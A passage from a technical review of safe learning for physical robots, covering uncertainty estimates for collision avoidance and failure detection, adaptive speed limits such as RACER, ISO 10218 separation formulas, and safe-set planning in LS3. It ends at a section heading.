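With λ = 2, the physical drone was still flying more slowly than intended at the end of training. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the planner may have been stuck with a poor strategy because the method did not encourage exploration. The uncertainty estimates may also have been too high, which would leave the robot "perpetually scared".

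Flying slowly can keep the uncertainty high, because the network takes the planned speed as an input and a drone that only flies slowly collects no data at high speeds. Similarly, a safety critic can keep overestimating an action's risk if the robot avoids that action.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, uses a mathematical example with the same structure. In terms of the cart, suppose it can always stop in time at low speed but can stop at high speed only if the floor has good grip. Slow drives then reveal nothing about the grip, so more of them will not reduce the uncertainty, even though it comes from missing knowledge. A single fast drive could show whether the grip is good. Young concludes that whether data can reduce uncertainty depends on how the data are collected.

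The cart therefore needs a way to test higher speeds. Kahn and colleagues proposed, as future work, combining their method with optimistic but still cautious exploration.

### Measuring uncertainty in large robot policies

Kahn's drone used networks with roughly 12,000 weights each. Many current robot policies are vision-language-action models, which have hundreds of millions or billions of weights and turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Researchers usually train them to imitate recorded demonstrations. They have mostly tested these models' uncertainty estimates on predicting whether a trained policy will fail at its task, for instance by missing a cup, so the results are indirect evidence about collisions during learning.

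Training several models of this size from scratch takes a lot of compute. Dropout isn't a ready substitute because it does not transfer directly to pretrained models trained without it, as Lee and Har (2026) point out in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*.

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation by fine-tuning two copies of one pretrained policy on the same data in different orders. The policies use flow matching, which starts with random numbers and shifts them in small steps until they form a sequence of actions. At each step, the network calculates the shift from the images and the instruction.

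The uncertainty score compares the shifts that the two copies would make from the same intermediate point. If *u*₁ and *u*₂ are these shifts and *s* runs from 0 for random numbers to 1 for finished actions, the difference between the copies is

D = ∫₀¹ s/(1 − s) · E[ ‖u₁ − u₂‖² ] ds

The factor *s*/(1 − *s*) is about 0.1 at *s* = 0.1 and 9 at *s* = 0.9, so disagreements near the end count most. Römer and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, D equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

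Comparing copies of a policy helps to distinguish missing knowledge from harmless variety. A cart can pass a box on the left or the right, so one policy may produce very different actions from different random numbers. Two copies that have learned both routes can still agree on how to continue from the same intermediate point.

Römer and colleagues tested the score after training, on two simulated benchmarks and a physical robot arm. Its balanced accuracy in detecting failures was 72% on average, compared with 64% for the next best method. It correctly classified 81% of successful attempts, which implies that it detected only about 63% of failures. On the physical arm, where they added unfamiliar objects such as fruit to the background, the balanced accuracy was 73%.

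More copies improved the results on the arm but took longer to run:

| Source of the disagreement | Balanced accuracy | Added time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Four fine-tuned copies | 78% | 251 ms |
| Two fine-tuned copies | 73% | 89 ms |
| Two fine-tuned copies, reduced calculation | 70% | 32 ms |
| One policy with randomly altered weights | 68% | 29 ms |

A 251-millisecond delay would be a problem for a fast vehicle. At 1.6 m/s, the drone would fly another 40 centimetres before the uncertainty estimate could affect its speed.

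The disagreement also appears to show where data are missing. When Römer and colleagues used it to choose which further demonstrations to collect for the physical arm, the average success rate reached 47%, compared with 39% for the best alternative with the same number of demonstrations.

### Cheaper estimates from a single policy

Lee and Har estimate uncertainty without fine-tuning. They create four altered versions of a policy by adding small random changes to some of its weights, hold the starting random numbers fixed, and measure how much the resulting actions differ. Only the original policy controls the robot. The idea is that small changes to the weights should have little effect where the training data determine the right action, and more effect elsewhere.

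The tests covered 12 sets of simulated tasks with changed objects, positions or surroundings. The results use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed attempt has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 50% is chance. The method averaged 87%, compared with 81% for sampling several actions from the unchanged policy, but it reached only 64% on one set where objects had moved.

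On a physical arm, Lee and Har trained a policy to put a green cup in a box, then tested it with a black cup. Their method predicted failures with an AUROC of 86% over 50 attempts. A novelty detector, which measures how much the policy's internal representation differs from those in earlier successful attempts, reached 95%, though it had averaged only 74% in simulation. Lee and Har suggest that novelty may predict failure better when the robot has just one task. Since every test used the black cup, the detector must have responded to more than the cup's colour to separate successes from failures.

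The size of the random changes required careful tuning. The best value in simulation was six times the best value on the physical arm, and a setting three times too large gave an AUROC of 40%, worse than chance. Lee and Har chose the setting for the arm using 30 attempts, including 10 failures. On average, the first warning came about halfway through a failed attempt, which may be too late for a robot that must slow down before contact.

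Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, use a single unaltered policy and measure how far its internal representation of the current input is from those of its training examples. With just one training example at distance *d*, their formula is approximately

uncertainty = 1 − e^(−d²/ℓ²)

where ℓ sets what counts as a large distance. The uncertainty is close to 0 for the training example itself, 0.63 at a distance of ℓ and 0.98 at 2ℓ. The full formula combines the distances to all stored examples. One version took about a fiftieth of the time needed to compare two policies, with similar results in simulation.

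*SAFE* (2025) describes a related measure, a detector that must be trained on a policy's internal features from both successful and failed attempts. On simulated tasks outside its training, its average AUROC was 78%, compared with 74% for the best measure of distance from familiar features. Measures based on the probabilities that a policy assigns to its own outputs scored between 54% and 62%. On familiar tasks, SAFE's advantage over the distance measure was only about one percentage point.

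Averaging uncertainty over time can also hide a brief rise just before a failure. If an uncertainty score is 0.1 for 95 steps and 0.9 for the last five, its average is only 0.14, even though those five steps matter most for a robot that adjusts its speed continuously. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) reports better failure predictions in simulation when it uses the highest score over short windows instead of the average.

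### Unfamiliar does not always mean dangerous

An uncertainty estimate can look more useful than it is if the test mixes easy and difficult tasks. In their simulations, Keller and colleagues compared the average uncertainty on each of ten tasks with the policy's success rate. The rank correlation was 0.75 for disagreement between two policies and 0.77 for one version of their own measure, where 1 would mean that success always falls as uncertainty rises. Simply counting the demonstrations for each task gave 0.82.

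A count of demonstrations is the same for every attempt at a task, so a robot can't use it to decide when to slow down. The uncertainty measures were little better. After further training, their AUROC for ranking starting positions within a task by risk of failure was 55% using the two policies and 61% using the best single-policy measure. Part of the difficulty was chance, since about 44% of the variation in success came from differences between repeated attempts at the same task from the same starting position, which no score based on the first image could predict.

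Keller and colleagues then made larger changes to the inputs and tested whether uncertainty rose. In this table, AUROC is the probability that a changed input has a higher score than an unchanged one from the same task:

| Change | Two policies | Best single-policy measure |
|---|---|---|
| Wrist camera blacked out | 100% | 100% |
| Typing error in the instruction | 82% | 97% |
| Main camera moved by 4 cm and 6° | 79% | 89% |
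| Light reduced to 40% | 77% | 84% |
| Target object moved by 10 cm | 69% | 82% |
| Target 75% hidden from the main camera | 60% | 69% |
| Mild noise in both images | 59% | 59% |

Both methods detected a typing error more reliably than a mostly hidden target. A robot that based its speed on these scores could slow down for a misspelled word but fail to slow down when the object in front of it was barely visible.

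Larger increases in uncertainty generally went with larger drops in success rate, but there were many exceptions. Among the changes that the single-policy measure detected almost perfectly, some reduced the success rate by less than 20 percentage points, while others caused complete failure. The measure detected some changes to the scene only moderately well, yet these reduced the success rate by about 40 points.

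Kahn's method is partly protected against this problem because its spread comes from collision predictions. Unfamiliar wallpaper should not slow the robot if it doesn't change the networks' predictions. A measure of distance from familiar images is not tied to collisions in this way. The critic in Shithil and Liu's USB experiment also measured uncertainty about risk rather than about the image. The robot responded with a hand-over rather than a change of speed, but the experiment is the closest recent evidence that such estimates can help a physical robot learn from images.

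### When the size of the spread is misleading

Kahn's formula adds λ times the spread directly to the score, so it depends on the size of the spread, whereas many uses of an uncertainty score only require it to rank situations correctly. Two theoretical arguments suggest that the size of the spread may not carry over from one network to another.

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, found that networks disagree less as they become wider. He suggests that a wide network may act like an average of many smaller ones, so separately trained networks give similar answers. He tested classifiers of handwritten digits, not robot policies, and found that disagreement fell with width while accuracy stayed about the same. The wider networks were slightly better at separating familiar images from unfamiliar ones, so the ranking of images by disagreement remained useful even though the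 amount of disagreement fell.

If wider networks reduced the spread in the earlier example from 3 to 1.5 without changing the average score, the estimated risk would fall from 50% to 18%. The best speed would then rise from 0.25 to 0.69 m/s, even though the robot knew no more about its surroundings. The designer would have to double λ to restore the original speed, and might discover this only after some collisions at the higher speed.

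Young shows mathematically that disagreement between networks can depend on how they were trained rather than on what remains uncertain given the data. In one type of training, the networks all converge to the same prediction even though the uncertainty remains. In another, where networks fit their data exactly, the variance between their predictions is proportional to the square of the scale of their initial random weights, so doubling that scale doubles the standard deviation even if the data stay the same. Young confirmed both effects in experiments with simple models, which don't show how often the effects occur in robot policies.

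A designer can adjust for some of these effects by setting a threshold from test runs. Lee and Har set theirs using only successful attempts, as do Römer and colleagues. This avoids having to produce failures, but it limits only the rate of false alarms during familiar, successful attempts and doesn't limit how many failures the detector misses.

### Other ways to use uncertainty

A robot can respond to uncertainty by checking its camera more often. Large policies usually plan a chunk of several actions and execute them before processing another image. *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (2026) estimates the uncertainty of each action in a chunk and uses it to decide how many to execute before planning again. The method compared well in simulation with other ways of choosing this number, and it needs only one generated chunk. If a cart travels at 1 m/s and each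 action lasts a tenth of a second, executing two actions instead of ten reduces the distance between images from 1 metre to 20 centimetres, but it does not reduce the cart's speed if it hits something.

Another recent system adjusts speed without estimating uncertainty. In *TempoVLA* (2026), the general-purpose model GPT-4o chooses the speed of a physical robot's next movements based on its progress so far. The robot completed 96% of its tasks, compared with 88% at the best fixed speed, and worked 21% faster on average. GPT-4o recognised when the arm was moving freely and when it was aligning or touching objects, and usually chose the slower settings. The result concerns task success rather than collisions, and depends on GPT-4o recognising risky phases.

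The speed of the off-road vehicle in *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control* (2026) does depend on learned uncertainty about how the vehicle will move. It averaged about 6.2 m/s over 3.3 kilometres and slowed down to pass between a tree and a ditch. As in Kahn's method, uncertainty alone carries no penalty, so the vehicle can drive fast on unpredictable ground if there is nothing nearby to hit. But its motion model doesn't use camera images, so it could not predict that a surface would be slippery, and the vehicle began to slide.

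## When lower speed reduces harm, and when limits can rise

Kahn's drone and model car slowed down when their collision estimates were uncertain. This works well if harm grows with speed, the robot can slow down without creating a new danger, and the warning comes early enough for it to brake. If the robot is eventually meant to drive fast, it must also be able to learn from gentle violations how to avoid violent ones. Each of these four conditions fails for some robots and tasks.

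### Impact energy

A robot of mass *m* moving at speed *v* has a kinetic energy of ½*mv*². A 5 kg cart has 6.4 joules at 1.6 m/s and 0.4 joules at 0.4 m/s, so a collision at a quarter of the speed involves a sixteenth of the energy. The cost that Kahn and colleagues use also grows with the square of the speed.

The formula is of little use for an arm that keeps pushing after contact, because its motors keep adding energy. For example, toppling a 100-gram block that is 10 cm high and 4 cm wide means raising its centre of mass by about 4 mm, which takes roughly 0.004 joules. An arm that pushes near the top will supply this at any speed unless it stops in time. A slow arm can also crush a hand against a table. Low speed helps in these cases only if it gives the robot time to detect the contact and stop.

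Lower speed may not reduce the number of violations either, since the violation indicator is the same for a touch and a crash.

### New dangers from slowing down

A cart can stop almost anywhere without falling over, but a legged robot may not be able to stop in the middle of a step. If its weight is beyond the foot it is standing on, it will fall unless it quickly puts the other foot down. Stopping also doesn't prevent collisions with moving obstacles. A person carrying a tray can walk into a stationary cart, and a slow cart stays in the person's way longer.

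A learned policy can fail at low speed simply because it has no experience of it. Hu, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *FreeSpeed*, slowed down policies that had learned from human demonstrations, without retraining them. A physical humanoid robot performed four tasks, such as putting a peach on a plate and pouring almonds. At normal speed, it succeeded in 93.8% of attempts. The simplest way to slow it down is to split every movement into smaller ones, but this made it fail much more often:

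| Requested speed | Success with simple slowing | Actual speed | Success with FreeSpeed | Actual speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × normal | 82.5% | 0.57 × | 96.2% | 0.68 × |
| 0.3 × normal | 66.2% | 0.37 × | 93.8% | 0.47 × |
| 0.2 × normal | 55.0% | 0.25 × | 90.0% | 0.40 × |

The paper's explanation is that slower movement produces out-of-distribution observations, which make the policy's next predictions worse. The figures measure task success after training, not collisions, but a robot can drop an object when a grasp fails.

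FreeSpeed avoids most of these failures by slowing down less. It measures how sharply the planned movement turns, as

*I* = 1 − cos θ

where θ is the largest angle between two successive movements in the plan. *I* is 0 for a straight line and 1 for a right-angled turn. The method then multiplies the length of each movement by

*f* = *f*_c + (*f*_s − *f*_c) e^(−λ*I*)

Here *f*_s is the requested speed, *f*_c is a value closer to normal speed, and λ sets how quickly the factor changes from one to the other. The robot therefore moves at the requested speed on straight stretches and returns towards its usual speed when it changes direction a lot, which in the demonstrations happened mainly during grasping and placing.

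The robot slows down least while it is handling objects, which is awkward if somebody has asked it to slow down for safety. A method based on collision risk would often slow it down most at those times. Robots that learn by trial and error can avoid this conflict by starting slowly, so that only low speeds are familiar.

Other work changes speed only to save time. Hu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSpeed*, train policies to imitate demonstrations at whichever speed suits each stage of a task. During training, the method stretches or compresses each stretch of a demonstration to several speeds, for example from 0.8 to 2.2 times the original, and selects the version with the lowest value of

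*J* = prediction error / (*w* + log *h*)

where *h* is the number of original time steps that the prediction covers and *w* is a constant. If the policy predicts 50 actions at a time and *w* is 1, doubling the speed raises the denominator from 4.9 to 5.6. The method then prefers the double speed unless it increases the prediction error by more than about 14%.

On a physical two-armed robot with cameras, AutoSpeed sped up four tasks by a factor of about 1.78 on average and raised success rates by 3 to 10 percentage points. The paper reports 20 trials per task, but success rates such as 77% and 83% are impossible with 20 trials, though they would be possible with 30.

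AutoSpeed usually slows down for delicate work, but its objective contains no term for damage. A straight movement past a wine glass is easy to predict, so the method may well double the arm's speed, quadrupling the energy of any collision with the glass.

### Braking in time

After a warning, a robot needs time to react and then distance to brake. If it reacts after *t* seconds and brakes at a constant rate *a*, it stops after

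distance = *v t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

With a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 2 m/s², this is 0.96 metres at 1.6 m/s and 0.12 metres at 0.4 m/s. Solving for the speed gives the fastest that the robot can travel and still stop within a distance *d*:

*v*_max = √( (*a t*)² + 2*a d* ) − *a t*

Suppose the cart turns a corner and a box comes into view half a metre ahead. The cart can stop in time if it is moving at 1.07 m/s or less. At 1.6 m/s, it travels 32 cm before the brakes take effect, then hits the box at about 1.36 m/s, with 72% of its original kinetic energy. The cart therefore has to slow down before the corner, when its camera doesn't yet show a box.

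Factories use the same calculation to keep robot arms away from people. The International Organization for Standardization revised ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, in 2025. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) describes how the new edition incorporates ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification that sets limits on speed, force and pressure for robots that work near people.

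One of its rules, speed and separation monitoring, requires the robot to slow down early enough to stop before it reaches a person. The permitted speed depends on the distance to the person. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give the usual formula, which in the notation above is

*v*_max = √( *v*_h² + (*a t*)² + 2*a*(*d* − *C*) ) − *a t* − *v*_h

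Here *v*_h is the person's approach speed, and *C* is a minimum distance that allows for sensing errors. If both are zero, the formula is the same as the one for the cart and the box.

For their experiments, Parma and colleagues assumed a person approaching at 1.6 m/s, a delay of 0.15 seconds, braking of 2.5 m/s² and a minimum distance of 0.25 metres. These are their own settings, not limits set by the standard. They give the following speeds:

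| Distance to the person | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|
| 2 m | 1.41 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.02 m/s |
| 1 m | 0.56 m/s |
| 0.49 m or less | 0 |

At 0.49 metres the arm must already be stopped, because the person covers 0.24 metres before the arm can react. Some systems use a simpler version. The robot cells in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) have an inner zone, where a person's presence stops the robot, and an outer zone, where the permitted speed rises linearly with distance.

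The rule can make a robot take much longer to finish its work. Parma and colleagues simulated an arm that moved objects back and forth near a person for 15,000 seconds. With the standard formula, the arm averaged 15% of its planned speed and completed 41 rounds. Another controller predicted the closest approach from the person's measured acceleration and could also steer the arm aside. With it, the arm completed 994 rounds but strayed far from the planned path. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from better prediction and how much from being able to steer around the person.

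A second rule, power and force limiting, permits contact but limits how hard it can be. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains how a limit on transferred energy becomes a limit on speed. If the body part acts like a spring of stiffness *k*, pressing it until the force reaches *F* takes an energy of *F*²/(2*k*). Setting this equal to the energy of the impact gives

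*v*_max = *F* / √(μ*k*), with μ = *m*_r *m*_h / (*m*_r + *m*_h)

where *m*_r and *m*_h are the effective masses of the robot and the body part. With an illustrative force limit of 100 newtons, a stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre, and masses of 4 kg and 1 kg, the robot may move at 0.5 m/s. An arm of unlimited mass could still move at 0.45 m/s, because a light hand gives way when the arm hits it.

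These rules require more reliable sensing than a network that estimates danger from images provides. The separation formula requires the distance to the person, and the margin *C* covers small measurement errors but not a person the sensor has missed. The cells with two zones use a laser scanner. Parma and colleagues tracked 18 points on the person's body with a camera and checked the person's position with a separate radar sensor. The formula also requires a known stopping distance, and the ISO (2025) standard includes safety functions that limit a robot's stopping time and distance. For force limiting, the designer has to know which body part the robot could hit.

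The rules also don't apply to many of the robots that might learn from camera images. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the exclusions from the first part of ISO 10218 include household products, service robots that deal with the public, and applications with mobile platforms. A company could still use the formulas for a delivery cart, but it would have to show separately that the cart's sensors are reliable enough.

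### What slow driving cannot teach

At higher speeds, the cart can still use what it learned from gentle bumps, such as what solid objects look like, as long as it allows for its longer stopping distance.

Skidding is different because, as in Young's example, a cart can't learn about the floor's grip by driving slowly. To follow a curve of radius *r* at speed *v*, the tyres must provide a sideways acceleration of *v*²/*r*. Suppose the radius is 1 metre, and the tyres can provide up to 6 m/s² on a dry floor and 3 m/s² on a wet one. The cart then skids above 2.45 m/s on the dry floor and above 1.73 m/s on the wet one. At 0.4 m/s, it needs only 0.16 m/s², so it follows the curve equally well on both floors.

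If the cart raises its speed in small steps, it will be going only slightly too fast when it first skids, and each step relies on experience from speeds just below the new one.

### RACER and its rising speed limit

Stachowicz and Levine (2024) used this approach in *RACER* to train a physical one-tenth-scale rally car on an outdoor course with uneven ground. The car received its own speed, readings from a motion sensor, and the directions of the next two checkpoints, calculated from GPS. It had no camera input. Its reward was its speed towards the next checkpoint.

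Most reinforcement learning maximises the average return, which is the total reward after an action, with later rewards counting for less. Rare crashes have little effect on this average. Suppose taking a corner fast gives a return of 100 in 95% of cases and 0, because of a crash, in the other 5%, while taking it slowly always gives 80. The fast option has the higher average, at 95. RACER instead maximises the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average over the worst outcomes:

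CVaR_α(Z) = E[ Z | Z is among the worst 1 − α of outcomes ]

Z is the return and α sets the degree of caution. With α = 0.9, only the worst 10% of outcomes count. If the car takes the corner fast, half of these are crashes, so the CVaR is 50. The slow option still scores 80, so it is the better choice by this measure.

To calculate a CVaR, the car needs to predict a whole distribution of returns. RACER trains several networks to do this and pools their predictions, which makes it sensitive to epistemic uncertainty. Suppose four networks predict a return of 100 with certainty, and a fifth predicts a 50% chance of a crash, which has a return of 0. The pooled prediction has a 10% chance of a crash, so the average return is 90 but the CVaR is 0. If RACER calculated a CVaR for each network and averaged the results, it would get 80. Stachowicz and Levine prove that pooling never gives a higher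 value than this average. They also show a simulated rollover in which only one network had predicted the danger.

Pooling the networks' predictions doesn't help if they all confidently predict a safe drive. RACER therefore also trains them to predict a wider spread of returns for actions beyond the current speed limit. This spread includes low returns, which reduces the CVaR of those actions.

The car starts with a low speed limit. The policy can request any speed *u*, but the car executes

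speed = *c* + *b* tanh( (*u* − *c*)/*b* )

where *c* is the midpoint between the lowest and highest permitted speeds, and *b* is half the distance between them. If the permitted range is 0 to 2 m/s, a request for 1 m/s remains 1 m/s and a request for 3 m/s becomes 1.96 m/s. Because the function is smooth, the training algorithm can calculate how a small change in the limit would affect the CVaR. It moves the limit in the direction that improves the average CVaR over recorded situations. As the car gains experience just below the limit, the networks become more certain about those speeds, and the limit can rise.

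The physical experiment compared RACER with SAC, a standard algorithm that maximises average return:

| Method | Failures during training | Failures above 2 m/s | Final lap time | Final speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 4 | 2 | 5.9 s | 2.92 m/s |
| RACER | 2 | 0 | 5.2 s | 3.32 m/s |

According to the paper's introduction, RACER cut failures by more than half, but the table shows a reduction of exactly half, from four to two. These counts are also too small to prove much. If each of the six failures had been equally likely to happen with either method, RACER would have had two or fewer about a third of the time.

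The simulations provide better evidence. A simulated car drove on flat and bumpy ground, and each rollover counted as a failure. The figures are averages over five training runs of 250,000 steps:

| Method | Rollovers, flat | Final speed, flat | Rollovers, bumpy | Final speed, bumpy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 287 | 5.87 m/s | 363 | 4.23 m/s |
| SAC with a safety critic | 245 | 5.91 m/s | 265 | 3.99 m/s |
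| RACER | 69 | 6.81 m/s | 100 | 4.59 m/s |
| RACER without epistemic uncertainty | 122 | 6.10 m/s | 165 | 4.60 m/s |
| RACER without the rising limit | 108 | 6.92 m/s | 152 | 4.67 m/s |

Without the rising limit, the car rolled over about 50% more often, mostly early in training, but its final speed was about the same. It still rolled over less than half as often as with SAC, so most of the improvement came from the other parts of the method. The comparison with the safety critic is somewhat unfair, because the critic didn't get the separate practice phase that Srinivasan and colleagues designed it for.

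Stachowicz and Levine also tested a simulated two-legged runner that had to stay upright. It fell 11 times with RACER and 152 times with SAC. The results list only one fall for MPPI, a planning method, but the speed and margin of error listed for MPPI are identical to RACER's, which suggests a copying mistake.

In Stachowicz and Levine's tests, α = 0.9 gave a faster final policy than ignoring risk, but performance dropped sharply at 0.95 and above. They suggest that caution can help because, with fewer crashes in the data, the networks can predict ordinary driving more accurately.

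### One limit or a speed for each situation

RACER has one speed limit for the whole course, while Kahn's planner chooses a speed for each image. A single limit can be too low on open ground and too high near a ditch. Suppose raising the limit would improve the CVaR by 2 points in 90% of recorded situations and lower it by 10 points in the remaining 10%. The average change is +0.8, so the limit rises even though the dangerous situations get worse. RACER's policy can still choose to drive slowly near the ditch, since it also maximises CVaR, but the limit no longer forces it to.

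A single speed limit works even when the robot doesn't recognise a danger. If Kahn's networks all mistake a glass door for an empty corridor, the planner drives towards it at full speed. A cart limited to 0.4 m/s would hit the same door with little energy. This protection disappears as the limit rises, and a thousand laps of a corridor without glass doors are no evidence of how the cart would respond to one. The designer should therefore lower the limit again when moving the cart to another building.

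A limit that rises must also start at a safe level. Stachowicz and Levine acknowledge that their method requires cautious actions to be available, such as driving slowly or doing nothing, and that some tasks have none. For a robot that has to keep moving to stay balanced, the designer would have to restrict something other than speed.

### Restrained movements learned in simulation

A designer can restrict the kinds of movement available to the robot. *SLAC* (Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín, 2025) does this for a household robot with two arms and a mobile base. The method first learns a set of restrained movements in a rough simulator, then uses them to learn a task on the real robot. It is unrelated to Safe SLAC.

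The simulator contained a whiteboard or a table but none of the actual tasks, and took less than 20 minutes to set up for each scene. In it, a network called a decoder learned to turn a short code into five seconds of movement. There were 1,024 possible codes, each made up of several parts. The training reward encouraged each part to control a different aspect of the situation, such as the position of the base or the direction of the camera. A second reward discouraged dangerous movements:

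*r*_safe = −0.01 ‖*a*‖² − 0.1 ‖*a* − *a*_prev‖² − 0.2 [collision] − 0.05 [excessive force]

*a* is the robot's current action and *a*_prev is the previous one. Each bracket is 1 if the event inside it happens and 0 otherwise. The first term penalises large movements and the second penalises sudden changes, so the decoder learns to produce gentle movements in general rather than to estimate the risk of each situation.

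On the physical robot, a new policy learned which code to choose. It received 50 points in space, computed from a depth camera's image, and seven measurements of the robot's own position. Training lasted 50 minutes per task, enough for about 600 choices. Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín compared the method with SERL, which learned detailed movements from scratch on the robot, and RLPD, which continued training with data from a simulated version of the task:

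| Task | Violations in training, SLAC | Violations, SERL | Violations, RLPD | Final success, SLAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe a whiteboard | 1 | 8 | 34 | 9 of 10 |
| Wipe a whiteboard behind an obstacle | 4 | 22 | 37 | 8 of 10 |
| Push rubbish into a tray | 0 | 6 | 26 | 9 of 10 |
| Sweep rubbish into a bag | 0 | 9 | 33 | 7 of 10 |

Neither of the other methods succeeded in more than 4 of 10 attempts at any task. The differences in violations are large, but the paper doesn't define what counted as a violation. It also includes no test of the method without the safety reward, so some of the reduction in violations may come from choosing a movement only once every five seconds, or from learning the task sooner.

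Four of SLAC's five violations happened in the task with the obstacle, which was missing from the simulator. The decoder could learn in simulation to touch the whiteboard gently, but the new policy had to learn on the real robot to avoid the obstacle.

Unlike RACER's speed limit, SLAC's restrictions don't loosen with experience, because the decoder stays fixed while the robot learns its task. If a task requires a quick or forceful movement that the decoder never learned, the robot can't perform it however long it practises. Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín suggest continuing to train the decoder on the real robot for more delicate tasks. The robot would then gain new movements, but would have to try them without first testing them in simulation.

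## Keeping plans close to states known to be safe

SLAC keeps a robot within a set of movements learned in a simulator. A designer can also require each of the robot's plans to end in a safe set, a group of states from which the robot is believed able to continue without violating a constraint. In 2021, LS3 (Latent Space Safe Sets) applied this idea to robots that learn from images.

### Evidence of safety and lack of evidence of danger

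A state can pass a risk check, because the estimated probability of a collision is low, without being in the safe set. The safe-set check requires positive evidence that the cart can carry on from that state, such as a record of it having reached the door from the same place.

Suppose the corridor has a side passage that the cart has never entered. The floor is clear, so a collision predictor estimates a 1% risk over the next few steps. Further in, the passage narrows until the cart cannot turn around or reverse out without scraping the wall. The cart has never reached the door from inside the passage, so the passage is outside the safe set.

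The two checks also disagree when the predictor rates a state in the safe set as risky. The gap between the box and the wall leaves the cart 5 cm to spare, and images taken there resemble those taken just before collisions, so the predictor estimates a 25% risk. But if the cart has driven through the gap and reached the door 50 times, the gap is in the safe set.

Past success is one kind of evidence that a state is safe, and a working backup manoeuvre is another. Mootz and colleagues used a backup manoeuvre, braking, to label the actions in their maze. They call a state recoverable if the ball can brake from it for ten actions without touching anything and end up at rest. Braking from a recoverable state always leads to another recoverable state, because the ball continues the same harmless stop. If a filter replaces every action it refuses with braking, the ball can therefore leave the recoverable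 set only when the filter accepts an unsafe action. If the filter accepts 2% of unsafe actions, 17% of proposed actions are unsafe and the filter's errors are independent, the ball still has an 18% chance of leaving the set within 60 actions.

The two kinds of evidence give different sets. For example, a cart parked at the end of the side passage is in the recoverable set because standing still does no harm, but it is outside a set based on reaching the door.

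When the robot uses a camera, a neural network has to classify which states belong to the safe set, so it can wrongly include a state where a glass door looks like an empty corridor.

### What LS3 learns

LS3 starts with recordings of constraint violations and of successful attempts, which may be slow or roundabout. An encoder compresses each 64-by-64-pixel image into a latent state of 32 numbers. Wilcox and colleagues trained the encoder to reconstruct images, using random cropping, and found that changing the size of the latent state made little difference. They then trained several networks on the latent states.

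The dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. It is a group of networks that each predict a probability distribution, so simulating the same actions twice can give different results. A value function estimates the total future reward, and another classifier recognises the goal.

The safe-set classifier learns to distinguish states in successful attempts from all other recorded states. With plain labels of 1 and 0, this would treat some good states unfairly. If the cart drives well for 30 steps and then hits the box, all 30 states get the label 0, including the starting line, from which it has often reached the door. Wilcox and colleagues therefore train the classifier *f* towards the target

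target for *s* = max( 1 if *s* is from a successful attempt and 0 otherwise, γ_S · *f*(*s*′) )

where *s*′ is the next state and γ_S is a number between 0 and 1. A state from a failed attempt now gets a high target if the robot went from it to a state that looks safe. If *f*(*s*′) is 0.9 and γ_S is 0.9, the target is 0.81 instead of 0.

This correction makes the classifier optimistic. Suppose a share *p* of the attempts that pass through a stretch of corridor succeed, and all the states in that stretch look alike. The classifier then settles at the value where

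*f* = *p* + (1 − *p*) γ_S *f*, which gives *f* = *p* / (1 − (1 − *p*) γ_S)

With γ_S = 0.9, a stretch where only 30% of attempts succeed scores 0.81, and with γ_S = 0.3 it scores 0.38. Wilcox and colleagues used 0.9 in two of their tasks and 0.3 in the other two, with a starting threshold of 0.8 in most of them. At the higher setting, the safe set can contain states from which the robot usually fails, so despite the set's name, inclusion means only that success is possible.

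A separate violation classifier learns from the recorded violations to estimate whether a latent state is forbidden. The planner looks ahead by applying the classifier to predicted states, so the classifier doesn't need to predict future violations as a safety critic does.

### The planner's two conditions

At each step, LS3 searches for the sequence of *H* actions with the highest expected reward, counting both the reward during the plan and the estimated value of its last state. The plan has to satisfy two conditions:

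P( last latent state is in the safe set ) ≥ δ_S

P( latent state violates the constraint ) ≤ δ_C at every earlier step

The first condition keeps a way back to familiar states, and the second rules out a collision on the way there. The paper's formula has 1 − δ_S in the first condition, but its experiments use a higher δ_S as the stricter setting, which matches the version given here.

In most tasks, the planner starts with 1,000 random action sequences and simulates each one 20 times. It keeps the best 100, draws new sequences that resemble them, and repeats the process for a total of five rounds. Each decision therefore takes about 100,000 simulated trajectories, which is feasible because each state is only 32 numbers. The robot executes the first action of the best plan, takes a new image and plans again.

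Both conditions allow more risk than they appear to. If no plan ends in the safe set, the planner multiplies δ_S by 0.8 and tries again, so it relaxes the requirement most when the robot is furthest from familiar states. The violation limit δ_C is 20% for each predicted state, whereas the problem Wilcox and colleagues set out to solve limits the probability of a violation over a whole episode. Small risks at each step can therefore again add up to a likely collision.

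### How the set grows

The robot only has to be able to return to the safe set within *H* steps. It doesn't have to actually return, since it makes a new plan after every action. Suppose the recorded demonstrations take the cart around the box, staying a metre away from it. With *H* = 5, the cart can cut the corner as long as it could rejoin the old route within five steps. If it reaches the door, all the states along the shortcut join the safe set, and the next shortcut can start from them.

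Wilcox and colleagues update the networks after every 10 episodes in simulation and every 5 on the physical robot. Successful episodes enlarge the set, and failed ones provide examples of states outside it.

The planning horizon, *H*, determines how far the robot can stray from the demonstrated routes. In a simulated block-pushing task, *H* = 3 worked best. With *H* = 1, the robot learned quickly but then barely improved, because it could hardly leave those routes. With a long horizon, it strayed too far and became unreliable, partly because errors in the learned dynamics build up over a long plan.

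### The experiments of 2021

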